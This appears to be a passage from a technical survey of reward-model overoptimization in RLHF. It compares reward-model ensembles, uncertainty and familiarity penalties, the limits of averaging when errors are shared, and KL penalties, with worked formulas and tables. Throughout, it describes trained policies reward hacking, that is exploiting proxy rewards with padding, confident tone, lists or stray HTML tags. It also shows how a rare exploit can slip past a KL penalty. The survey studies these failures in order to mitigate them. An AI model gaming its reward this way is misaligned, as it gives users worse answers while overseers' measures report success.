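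| Task and policy | Before reinforcement learning | One reward model | Ensemble with variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 |
| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 |

On AlpacaFarm, training against one reward model made the policy worse, while the ensemble kept it near its starting level. On TL;DR, the ensemble did worse than the single reward model every time. Ono and colleagues used these methods as baselines for their own, and four of the six ensemble results come from a single training run. The ensemble's smaller members could also explain part of its poorer performance on TL;DR, though larger ones did not help the Pythia 1B policy. Together with the earlier experiments,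 the table suggests that the variance penalty protects the policy where optimization is doing harm, but may not raise quality everywhere.

### Averaging weights instead of scores

Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, fine-tune several reward models from the same pretrained model, with different data orders, learning rates and dropout rates. The models can also start from different checkpoints of the preceding fine-tuning stage. They then average the models' weights to produce one reward model that takes no more compute to run than a single member.

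Averaging the weights of fine-tuned reward models works because shared pretraining keeps the models close enough. Averaging two networks trained from scratch would usually produce a poor network. When Ramé and colleagues blended pairs of reward models and tested them on unfamiliar examples, each blend's accuracy was at least the correspondingly weighted average of the two models' accuracies.

They also claim that weight averaging handles wrong labels better than score averaging does. Each training run memorizes mislabelled examples in its own way. In their account, averaging the weights preserves the patterns the runs share and weakens what each has memorized, while averaging the scores retains the memorized errors. That would help explain why the mean rule failed on flipped labels in Coste and colleagues' experiments.

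On a summarization task, a policy trained against the averaged model beat one trained against a single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons, according to a separate preference model. Averaging more models, up to ten, raised an independent control reward and delayed its collapse. This delay would be expected if averaging removes some of the noise but leaves other faults in place. But the averaged model gives only one score per response, so it cannot measure the disagreement needed for a penalty. A team that also wants a disagreement penalty would have to keep and run the separate models.

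### A reward model that reports its own uncertainty

In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a single reward model to predict a range of possible ratings for each response, expressed as quantiles, and use the median as the score. They then use held-out data to find how wide the ranges must be to contain the actual rating 90% of the time. A wide range signals an unreliable score.

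They use the ranges in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The distance from that average, divided by the group's standard deviation, is the response's advantage. Pan and colleagues estimate how much of the variance within the group is real and how much is noise, and multiply each advantage by

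signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance of that response)

This is the ratio from the noise-only model, computed separately for each response. Like a Bayes estimate, it shrinks uncertain scores towards the average, both high and low, so it avoids penalizing uncertain low scores too heavily.

In their illustration, a prompt asks for a brief tip. A good answer scores 8, a padded one scores 20, and the group's average is 9. Ordinary GRPO gives the good answer an advantage of −0.15 and the padded one +1.66. The new weight reduces the padded answer's advantage to nearly zero. But the method leaves the inflated average at 9, so its formula still gives the good answer a negative advantage.

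The researchers tested how well each method predicted ratings on three datasets, using only the half of the responses for which its uncertainty was lowest. The new model explained 54%, 79% and 99% of the variance in ratings, against 40%, 63% and 88% for a conventional ensemble. In the abstract, the researchers also claim less reward hacking, but they only report tests of predictions on fixed datasets and leave broader tests in reinforcement learning to future work.

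### Uncertainty on unfamiliar responses

If uncertainty rises as the policy's responses become less familiar, a penalty on it will act on extrapolation error too.

Coste and colleagues tracked the variance between ensemble members during PPO. When the policy optimized the mean score, the variance nearly tripled with correct labels. With flipped labels, it started much higher and grew about 2.5-fold. The flipped labels can explain the higher start but not the growth, because the labels and the reward models stayed the same while the responses changed. The growth could come from unfamiliar responses or from optimization toward responses that one member overrates. With flipped labels and a variance penalty of λ = 0.1, the variance grew by only about 20%, so the penalty kept the policy away from responses on which the members disagreed.

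The ranges Pan and colleagues compute are less dependable here. They reflect how much ratings vary for responses like those in the training data, and the calibration assumes new responses come from the same distribution. Pan and colleagues warn that a severe distribution shift during policy optimization could make the ranges unreliable.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measure unfamiliarity directly, with a single reward model. They train a small second network to predict the activations at one of the reward model's internal layers, using ordinary responses from the policy. The second network predicts well on familiar responses and badly on unusual ones. At selection time, they subtract λ times the squared prediction error from each response's reward and keep the response with the highest result. Training the predictor requires prompts and sampled responses, but no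 ratings.

They tested the method with best-of-N up to N = 512, using Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the policy. The predictor was trained only on responses to GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems. MATH-500 has harder mathematics problems, and BIG-Bench Hard mostly covers other kinds of reasoning. The table shows accuracy in percent, first at the best N and then at N = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
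|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3, 71.5 | 11.5, 8.5 | 17.3, 1.7 |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6, 81.1 | 12.3, 10.1 | 18.5, 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3, 80.3 | 13.6, 11.9 | 22.9, 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline at large N and raised the peak. On the other two sets, the best strategy was to ignore the reward model and choose the most familiar response. Yu and colleagues conclude that the reward model had become misleading on these harder problems. A penalty can't make a bad reward informative, though it can limit the damage.

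In one set of tests on GSM8K at N = 512, accuracy was 81.0% when the second network predicted the reward model's own activations, but at most 74.9% when it predicted the output of a randomly initialized network. A more powerful predictor also did slightly worse, because it learned to predict the activations for unusual responses too. For a simplified case with a linear reward and strong assumptions, the paper proves that the method's advantage over ordinary best-of-N grows at least as fast as the square root of log N.

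In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution first among 1,000 candidates, and the penalty moved it to 996th. Yu and colleagues attribute the solution's high prediction error to its not using the answer format the prompt asked for, so some of the gain may come from better compliance with the format. The penalty could miss a wrong solution in the usual format, or a familiar answer whose score is too high because a rater made a mistake. The method addresses extrapolation error but not estimation noise.

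For the factual assistant, averaging would reduce the effect of raters' stray clicks, and a penalty on disagreement or unfamiliarity should lower the scores of 900-word answers. Neither would do much about the confident tone if every ensemble member had learned to reward it, because an error they all share causes no disagreement.

### What caution costs

Fine-tuning five copies of a reward model takes little compute compared with pretraining a larger one, but each added member increases the memory and compute needed for scoring. Ono and colleagues found that their three small members added no time per training step, but full-sized members would need more memory. Yu and colleagues' familiarity penalty adds two forward passes per response, which can run in parallel with scoring.

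Calibration is harder to achieve. Hahami and colleagues calculate that a variance estimated from five members has a typical relative error of 71%. By the same formula, reducing the error to 20% would take 51 members. The training data also omit raters' confidence. A rater who is 51% sure records the same choice as one who is 99% sure, so Hahami and colleagues recommend collecting degrees of confidence and using a training loss that preserves them. Pan and colleagues' method needs calibration data, so they set aside 20% of each training set for this purpose.

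The penalty also rejects some good responses. If B's mean score of 2.6 in the first example is accurate, choosing A loses 0.6. This may have happened with the Qwen2.5 3B policy on TL;DR. Training against one reward model had raised its win rate from 35.6% to 89.9%, so there was little sign of harm to prevent, and the ensemble reached only 81.8%. A team can check for this loss by collecting prompts on which the mean and the penalized score choose different responses, then asking an independent judge to compare the two responses. If the judge usually prefers the one with the higher mean, λ is too large.

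## Errors that all the reward models share

Suppose the three ensemble members from the earlier example also score a third response, C. It gets its facts wrong and has a true reward of 1, but it ends with "Hope that settles it". All three learned from the same training answers to overrate that phrase, so they score C at 3.9, 4.0 and 4.1.

C has a higher mean, minimum and penalized score than A or B. Increasing λ can't move C below A, because their scores have the same variance.

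### How far averaging can go

Suppose an ensemble has J members, each with error variance σ², and the errors of two members have an average correlation of ρ. The variance of the mean error is the sum of J variances and J(J − 1) covariances, divided by J²:

Var(mean error) = σ² (1/J + (J − 1)ρ/J)

With independent errors it would be σ²/J. The correlated ensemble therefore reduces error variance as much as this number of independent members:

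J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.6, almost all of the benefit comes from the first few members:

| Members | Variance of the mean error | Equivalent independent members |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00σ² | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.68σ² | 1.47 |
| 20 | 0.62σ² | 1.61 |
| No limit | 0.60σ² | 1.67 |

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a more favourable result. It proves that gains in an ensemble's average reward carry over to the true reward when the two are close. But adding members only brings the ensemble's average closer to the average over all reward models of that kind, which includes any error they share.

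### Why the scores cannot reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse what averaging removes and what disagreement can detect. In the simplest version, each member's error is the sum of a shared part *c* and an individual part *u*, all independent of one another. If disagreement is the variance of the members' scores on one response, then

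Var(mean error) = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

Expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J

Averaging reduces the individual part of the members' errors but not the shared part, and disagreement reflects only the individual part. The variance of the mean error and the expected disagreement add up to σ², the error variance of a single member. For five members with σ² = 1 and a correlation of 0.6, the mean error has a variance of 0.68 and the expected disagreement is 0.32. At a correlation of 0.95, these become 0.96 and 0.04. For members of a given accuracy, averaging therefore removes less of the error when they agree more closely.

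Afrin and Shihab also prove that no calculation on the scores alone can recover the shared part. Leaving aside any constant that a member adds to all responses to a prompt, each score equals the true quality *q* plus the member's error *e*. Now take any function *h* of the response that averages zero over the candidate responses. Add it to the true quality and subtract it from every member's error:

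(q + h) + (e − h) = q + e

If a change in true quality is cancelled out by an opposite change in the error that all the reward models share, every score stays the same. So does every statistic computed from the scores, including the disagreement between models.

Response C's scores fit a true reward of 1 with errors of 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1 as well as they fit a true reward of 4 with errors of −0.1, 0 and 0.1, so a team can't tell from the scores alone whether C is an exploit or an excellent answer. The team also needs either outside evidence of quality or an assumption about how the errors are structured. CARE, a method that estimates shared influences on judges' scores without correct labels, relies on assumptions of this kind, and its estimates depend on them.

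### How much best-of-N can lose

A shared error does more damage as search grows, because best-of-N selects for it. Afrin and Shihab bound the expected regret, which is the gap in true reward between the best of the N responses and the one the ensemble selects:

Expected regret ≤ 2√(2v ln N)

Here *v* measures the spread of the mean error. The selected response scores at least as high as the response with the highest true reward, so if its true reward is lower, a larger mean error must make up the difference. The regret therefore cannot exceed the gap between the largest and smallest mean errors among the N responses. The expected largest error is at most √(2v ln N), and the expected smallest is at least −√(2v ln N).

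For normal errors, *v* is the variance of the mean error. With N = 100 and σ = 1, the bound is 6.1 for one member and 2.7 for five independent members, but 5.0 for five members whose errors have a correlation of 0.6. The bound is loose, and average regret never exceeded 12% of it in simulations with normal errors. It's therefore better for comparing ensembles than for predicting losses.

The bound assumes that the method of combining scores is fixed, the errors average zero over the candidates for a prompt, and their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance *v*. If the stock phrase adds 3 points to one response in a thousand, it contributes only 0.009 to the error variance, but *v* would have to be about 0.65 to meet the tail condition because the error is rare and large. Using the measured variance in the formula would make the ensemble look far safer than it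 is.

A version of the bound covers search that adapts to earlier scores, provided the errors still meet these conditions given the search's full history. Reinforcement learning can violate this requirement by moving the policy towards responses that the members overrate.

Afrin and Shihab also audited five reward models from three model families. In one audit, a reward model from a fourth family stood in for the true reward, and an ensemble of four was equivalent to about 1.5 independent members. At N = 32, using four members instead of one reduced the overrating of selected responses by 33% for one policy and 46% for another, but reduced regret by only 10% and 16%. The audit compared a single reward model with a single ensemble, so the choice of models may explain some of the difference.

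A second audit tested all 31 combinations of the five models on school-level mathematics problems, using exact answers to determine the true reward. At N = 32, the full ensemble selected a correct solution 2.8 percentage points more often than its individual members did on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). It selected a correct solution for only 10% of the test problems, although 37% had one among their candidates. No other way of combining the scores clearly beat the mean. This is a narrow test because the policy solved only 3% of problems per attempt.

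### Different seeds, same exploits

Earlier evidence of shared errors came from training runs. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes. Each run used a different random seed, which changed the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times with different seeds, producing 25 reward models for each task and size.

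The 25 models were almost equally accurate on familiar examples, but they often disagreed about which response was best. When the largest models picked the best of 16 summaries, two models from the same pretraining run agreed 57% of the time, compared with 40% for models from different runs.

The researchers compared ensembles of five reward models that shared a pretraining run with ensembles of five from different runs. The ensembles used the largest members and chose the best-of-N response by their mean score. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which a larger reward model preferred that response to an ordinary one.

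| Task | One reward model | Shared pretraining | Different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, N = 64 | 85.3 | 87.3 | 90.0 |
| Assistant answers, N = 32 | 77.9 | 80.5 | 81.6 |

Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs also helped in reinforcement learning. With these ensembles, the larger reward model's score fell under optimization only when the members were of the smallest size. But the larger model was trained on the same ratings as the ensemble. Judgments by PaLM 2, a language model that was not trained on those ratings, showed more overoptimization.

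Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for exploits that every ensemble member rewarded, even when the members had been pretrained differently. In the preference data for the assistant task, lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers. After reinforcement learning, roughly half of the policy's answers were lists, both when the ensemble supplied the reward and when three of its five members were each used alone. On a summarization task, summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. Policies trained for factual consistency wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers.

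These exploits probably have different causes. Raters slightly preferred longer summaries, and optimization made summaries far longer than any they had rated. A short summary without numbers makes fewer claims that could conflict with the source. Even reward models that measured consistency perfectly would all score it highly, because the reward leaves out informativeness.

Eisenstein and colleagues, who used human preferences for the summaries and assistant answers, got less encouraging results than Coste and colleagues. The ensemble members in the Coste study learned from a gold model's labels, so there were no human habits for them all to pick up.

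### Do different model families make different mistakes?

Ensemble members from different developers might share fewer errors than members that differ only in pretraining seed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared language models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, when two models both answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected from random choice. Models from the same developer agreed more often, but more accurate models also shared more errors, even after controlling for developer. Replacing ensemble members with stronger models could therefore make the ensemble's remaining errors more alike.

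In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine language models from seven families as judges. The models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Their errors had a correlation of about 0.44 between models from the same family and 0.39 between models from different families. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

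Some of those items are ambiguous, so a judge could differ from the majority without being clearly wrong. But the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.0 independent ones on RewardBench, a benchmark where each response pair has a fixed correct choice.

Other measurements also show that the effective number of judges is well below the actual number. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones, and finds that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate shared errors. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling for online shops, 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. Error correlations averaged 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them. The SynthAVE panel still outperformed every individual judge, whereas the best judge in Kohli's tests matched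 or beat the panel. Repeated votes from one model add even less information, and *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports correlations of 0.66 to 0.97 between them.

These studies use fixed sets of items, so they don't show what happens when training pushes a policy toward shared errors. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) tests this more directly by training a policy on the average score of four evaluators from different model families, one of them the policy itself. Accuracy on mathematics problems improved at first, then declined while the average score kept rising.

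### Making the members more different

A team can still try to reduce the correlation. By Kohli's calculation, lowering the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.20 would make the nine judges equivalent to 3.5 independent judges instead of 2.2. What the team should vary depends on where the shared error comes from.

Changing the architecture won't help much if the shared errors come from the ratings. *One Bias After Another* (2026) suggests that reward models may learn from widely used preference data to favour the recognizable styles of certain model families. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) finds that reward models built on Llama and Gemma start with different biases and become more alike as preference training continues. More training on the same ratings can therefore remove a bias inherited from pretraining, but every reward model also learns any errors in the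 ratings.

For the factual assistant, training reward models with new seeds or from other model families probably wouldn't remove the bonus for a confident tone, since the bonus comes from the ratings. Ratings from people who had checked the facts would address the cause. The team could also add a different kind of check, such as comparing claims with reference documents. *JuryProbe* (2026) applies this idea to panels of judges that miss the same factual errors. It sends high-risk acceptances to a check against evidence. Verifiers can also miss the same errors, so adding a second one doesn't guarantee independence.

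### Finding out whether it worked

More disagreement doesn't show that the new ensemble is better, because a new member with very noisy scores increases disagreement while leaving the shared error almost unchanged. To measure the improvement, the team needs an outside measure of quality (an anchor) for a random sample of the optimized policy's responses. For the assistant, this could be a fact-checker's score. After putting all scores on a common scale, the team can subtract the anchor from each member's score to get that member's error, then check whether the variance of the mean error has fallen.

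A noisy anchor makes shared error look larger than it is, because each anchor mistake enters every member's measured error. In a simulation by Afrin and Shihab, the true variance of the mean error was 0.625, but using one anchor with a noise variance of 1 gave an estimate of 1.626. A second anchor with independent mistakes can correct this. The covariance of the mean errors measured against the two anchors estimates the true variance, because the anchors' unrelated mistakes cancel on average. In the simulation, this estimate was 0.623. The earlier estimate that four members were worth 1.5 used a single reward model as the anchor, so it may be too low.

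Using two reward models as anchors is risky, even if they come from different families. Afrin and Shihab compared a reward model based on Llama with one based on Mistral and found that the two models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. At least one of the models must have measured quality poorly on the open-ended prompts. Anchors that work differently from each other, such as an exact verifier and a held-out judge, are more likely to make independent mistakes.

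Guaranteeing a limit on regret requires much more data than estimating the variance. Afrin and Shihab tried to certify such a limit with 80 pairs of responses, but it was too loose to be useful. They estimate that a precise limit would need about 100,000 pairs. A team can still find shared exploits with a smaller audit if it also checks a separate sample of high-scoring responses on which the reward models agree.

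## What a KL penalty does about extrapolation

Disagreement between reward models doesn't reveal an error when they all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. A KL penalty doesn't depend on disagreement, because it penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference policy regardless of the reward models' scores.

### The objective and its optimum

With a KL penalty, the optimizer maximizes

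J(π) = E_π[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here *r* is the proxy reward, π the policy and π_ref the reference policy. The penalty subtracts β units of reward for each nat of divergence. This β is unrelated to the β in Gao and colleagues' curves.

The best policy has a simple form, which Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, use to explain the penalty. KL is the average of log(π/π_ref), so J is the average of r − β log(π/π_ref) over the policy's responses. Moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

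J(π) = −β E_π[log(π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)))]

The terms π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) don't sum to one over all responses. Dividing them by their sum, Z, turns them into a probability distribution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

Z doesn't depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is zero when two distributions match and positive otherwise. J is therefore highest when π = π*.

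Z cancels when we compare two responses:

π*(a)/π*(b) = π_ref(a)/π_ref(b) × exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

A response that is a thousand times rarer than another under the reference policy needs a reward advantage of 6.9β to become equally common. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image-generating models, points out that if the reference policy gives both responses the same probability, only the proxy, including its errors, determines which becomes more common.

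Suppose the factual assistant's reference policy gives careful answers 70% of the time, overconfident ones 29.9% and padded 900-word ones 0.1%. The reward model scores them 1, 1.5 and 4. The formula gives these percentages:

| β | Careful | Overconfident | Padded | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 70.0 | 29.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 64.3 | 35.3 | 0.4 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 57.7 | 40.6 | 1.7 | 0.06 |
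| 0.5 | 36.5 | 42.4 | 21.1 | 1.04 |
| 0.3 | 2.9 | 6.5 | 90.6 | 5.98 |

At β = 1, padded answers stay rare even though they score highest. Overconfident answers still become more common, because the reference policy already gives them often. At β = 0.3, padded answers dominate.

### How training applies the penalty

The reward model usually scores a response once, at the end, while training charges for KL token by token. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the penalty at each token as

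β × (log probability under the policy − log probability under the reference)

These penalties add up to β times the log ratio for the whole response. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.9 and the reference gives it 0.3, the log ratio is 1.1, so the penalty is 0.11 points at β = 0.1. A token earns a bonus if the policy gives it a lower probability than the reference does, but the average penalty over the policy's own samples is never negative.

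How the KL penalty is implemented affects training. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, show that subtracting the log ratio from the reward gives, on average, the correct gradient for the objective above. Putting the same log ratio directly into the training loss only adds noise, because its gradients average to zero over the policy's samples, and some of their runs became unstable.

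GRPO commonly puts a different estimate in the loss, u − 1 − log u, where u is the token's reference probability divided by its policy probability. This estimate has the right average value but the wrong gradient. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) points out that the gradient omits each token's effect on which tokens follow, and therefore on the KL penalty later in the response.

In Shah and colleagues' experiments, GRPO's version of the KL penalty trained stably but produced weaker models. With Qwen2.5-7B and β = 0.05, subtracting the log ratio from the reward instead raised scores by a relative 6% on mathematics tests and 19% on science questions outside the training domain. A value of β that works in one implementation may therefore not suit another.

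### Penalties, caps and early stopping

A KL cap limits divergence instead of penalizing it. If the cap is tight enough to matter, the best policy has the same form as before, with β set so that the KL equals the cap.

A KL penalty and a KL cap behave differently when the reward model's errors are larger than expected. If the reward model scored padded answers at 10 instead of 4, a penalty with β = 1 would let their share of the assistant's output grow from 1.7% to 87%. A cap of 0.06 nats would limit that share to 2.6%, however high their score.

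Early stopping leaves the objective unchanged. The team trains without a penalty and keeps a checkpoint from before quality declines, choosing it by its KL or, better, by an independent judge's scores.

### Why staying close should help

Teams often train a reward model on pairs of responses from the model that later serves as the reference policy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual argument for the KL penalty, which is that a policy that stays close to this model keeps producing responses the reward model can score accurately.

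This argument assumes that the reference policy's outputs resemble the responses in the reward model's training data. They may not if the raters scored other models' responses, or if the team fine-tuned the reference policy after collecting the ratings.

It also assumes that a small average divergence means few unfamiliar responses. But if a policy is one nat from the reference, 22% of its responses could be of a kind that the reference gives once in a thousand times.

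Korbak and colleagues make the strongest case for the penalty, and it doesn't depend on errors in the reward. They read the closed-form optimum as Bayesian inference, where the reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence from the reward, and the optimum is the posterior. Without the penalty, the best policy gives only the highest-scoring response, even if the reward model is perfect. The penalty preserves the reference policy's fluency and variety. They also note that some methods that aren't equivalent to reinforcement learning work well by minimizing divergence from a target distribution, which suggests that the divergence term accounts for much of the success.

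However, the Bayesian reading takes the reward as given. A score of 4 counts as equally strong evidence for a familiar 100-word answer and for a 900-word answer unlike any the raters saw. Someone who knew the reward model was unreliable on long answers would discount its scores there, as an uncertainty penalty is meant to do. The KL penalty instead relies on the prior to keep such answers rare. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that policies can exploit reward models and that their account gives little guidance on choosing settings.

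### Two sweeps in which the penalty gave no protection

Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty using a policy and a reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. A stronger penalty made the gold reward level off earlier, but at any given KL the gold reward was the same with or without a penalty. They compare the effect to early stopping.

At a given KL, the penalized runs had a higher proxy reward, and so a larger gap between proxy and gold reward. This may be because, according to the closed form, the penalized optimum has the highest proxy reward of any policy at its KL, and part of that extra reward can be error.

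This result casts some doubt on the idea that a KL penalty is the right mitigation for extrapolation error. Gao and colleagues attributed most of the gold reward's decline to extrapolation error, and they trained the reward models on the initial policy's responses, as the argument for the penalty requires. But they warned that their result for the penalty may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO's small updates also restrained the policy somewhat, even in the runs without a KL penalty. Gao and colleagues could not explain why this indirect restraint seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty.

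Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, ran a similar sweep with a language model as the judge. They used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, to assign gold scores from 0 to 9, and trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to predict those scores directly, without reasoning first. This smaller model was the judge in GRPO training of Llama-3.1-8B. On held-out responses it agreed closely with the gold model, with an agreement score of 0.88, where 1 is perfect.

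They tried penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, as well as no penalty. All the policies showed similar reward hacking.

Some details of the setup may have weakened the penalty. The judge was trained on responses from a pool of models rather than from the policy being trained, so staying near the reference policy did not guarantee responses similar to the judge's training data. GRPO also divides scores by the group's standard deviation, so when that deviation is 0.2, a weight of 0.1 amounts to a penalty of only 0.02 points per nat on the judge's original scale. The effective penalty shrinks further as scores bunch together near the maximum. A much larger weight might have prevented the hacking, though perhaps by also preventing most of the learning.

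### Experiments in which it helped

Ackermann and colleagues found clear gains from a KL penalty in some settings. They trained Qwen2.5 models on AlpacaFarm's general instructions with a reward model, and on GSM8K's math problems with either a language model judge or an exact rule for checking answers. The table gives win rates against reference responses for AlpacaFarm and accuracy for GSM8K, both in percent.

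| Task and policy size | Before reinforcement learning | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, 0.5B | 12.8 | 12.8 | 16.9 |
| AlpacaFarm, 1.5B | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 |
| AlpacaFarm, 3B | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 |
| GSM8K with judge, 0.5B | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 |
| GSM8K with judge, 1.5B | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 |
| GSM8K with rule, 0.5B | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 |
| GSM8K with rule, 1.5B | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 |

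The AlpacaFarm experiments used early stopping both with and without the penalty, so early stopping alone doesn't explain the gain. The penalty strength was also tuned at each model size, which gave the penalty several chances to improve the results.

The largest gain came with the GSM8K judge, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that was given the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. Ackermann and colleagues found that a policy trained without regularization exploited this judge with excessive brackets and new HTML tags. Such text is probably very unlikely under the reference policy, so a KL penalty would strongly discourage it. With the exact rule there was less to exploit, and the penalty lowered the smaller model's score by 8 points. Some developers have dropped the penalty for rule-based rewards, while others keep it for stability. The paper's method, gradient regularization,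 outperformed the KL penalty in every row of the table.

Ackermann and colleagues also tested reference resets, which periodically replace the reference policy with the current one. On the TL;DR summarization task, resets raised Pythia 1B's win rate, as judged by the gold model, from 62.2% with a fixed reference to 78.1%. Win rates rose by 8 and 16 points for two of the other three models and barely changed for the last.

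In theory, resetting the reference policy should be equivalent to weakening the penalty. Each stage multiplies the policy by exp(r/β), so the optimum after *i* stages is the same as with a single penalty of β/*i*. Yet no fixed β tried for Pythia 1B matched the resets. The reward model became more accurate on the policy's responses as training settled between resets, even though the resets let the policy move further from its starting point. Distance from the original reference is therefore not enough to determine where a reward model can be trusted.

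### Choosing β and recognizing over-constraint

Only the ratio r/β affects the optimum, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A published value of β means little without the scale of the rewards.

The formula can give a starting value for β. If the reward model might overrate some unfamiliar answers by 3 points, and these are a thousand times rarer than ordinary ones, β must exceed 3/6.9, or about 0.43, to stop them becoming equally common. The team can then train with several values above and below this one, as well as with no penalty, and plot an independent judge's scores against KL. If the penalized and unpenalized runs lie on one curve, early stopping would work as well as the penalty. If the penalized runs lie on a higher curve, the penalty improves the policy in a way that early stopping cannot.

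A β that is too large limits good changes to the policy as well as bad ones. Ono and colleagues swept β on TL;DR and found that larger values kept the policy at a lower KL but reduced exploration. They argue that the penalty controls how far the policy moves but not in which direction. When Shah and colleagues trained models against exact answer checks, which left little reward error to guard against, larger β lowered accuracy.

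Two signs of over-constraint are that the independent score is still rising with KL when the policy stops moving, and that the reference policy's known faults persist at close to their old rates. Suppose the assistant's reference policy answers a hard question correctly 5% of the time, and the reward model scores the correct answer 1 point above the usual wrong one. With β = 1, the optimal policy is correct only 13% of the time. With β = 0.2, it is correct 89% of the time, but the same β would make padding almost universal in the earlier example, so no single β fixes both problems.

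The penalty works best when the reference policy is already good. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) also emphasizes this condition. When a verifier accepts both a correct answer and a wrong one, the two earn equal reward, so the optimal policy produces them in the same proportions as the reference policy at any β. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports a case in which training without a penalty would have improved on those proportions. Raising β to 0.3 reduced accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

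If no β allows enough improvement without leading the policy to answers that the reward model scores inaccurately, the team can collect ratings on the current policy's responses and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues use their reinforcement learning curve to estimate the benefit. Splitting a distance *d* into *k* rounds and retraining the reward model for each one increases the gold reward by the curve's decline coefficient times *d* ln *k*. With the earlier coefficients of 1 and 0.2 and *d* = 10, four rounds would raise the gold reward from 5.4 to 8.2. The estimate assumes that the coefficients stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. It predicts no reduction in the loss from estimation noise.

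## High-reward failures that cost little KL

Because KL divergence is an average, a policy can stay close to the reference policy even if a small share of its responses are ones the reference would almost never produce. If the proxy reward for those responses is high enough, a KL penalty won't prevent them.

### What an exploit costs

Suppose an exploit has probability *q* under the reference policy, and the new policy raises it to α without changing the relative frequencies of all other responses. The divergence is then

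KL = α ln(α/q) + (1 − α) ln((1 − α)/(1 − q))

If *q* is one in a million and α is 5%, the first term is 0.54 and the second is −0.05, so the KL divergence is 0.49 nats. If the exploit scores 20 points above a normal response, the average proxy reward rises by about 1 point. With β = 0.1, the KL penalty is 0.05 points.

Exploits that the reference policy already produces now and then cost even less:

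| Reference probability | KL at 5% of responses | KL at 50% | KL at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.49 | 6.21 | 13.82 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.15 | 2.76 | 6.91 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.04 | 1.61 | 4.61 |

The objective does not limit the exploit to 5%. The closed-form optimal policy multiplies the exploit's odds by exp(20/β), so at β = 0.1 it produces the exploit almost every time. The KL divergence is then 13.8 nats, a penalty of 1.4 points against a reward gain of 20. Holding the one-in-a-million exploit to 5% would require a β of about 1.8, which would also suppress most useful changes worth a point or two.

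In practice, an exploit's rarity may protect the policy more than the KL penalty does. Reinforcement learning can't reward a response until the policy has sampled it. If the exploit's probability stays at one in a million, a run of 500,000 samples has only a 39% chance of producing it. An exploit with a probability of 1% turns up in the first few hundred samples.

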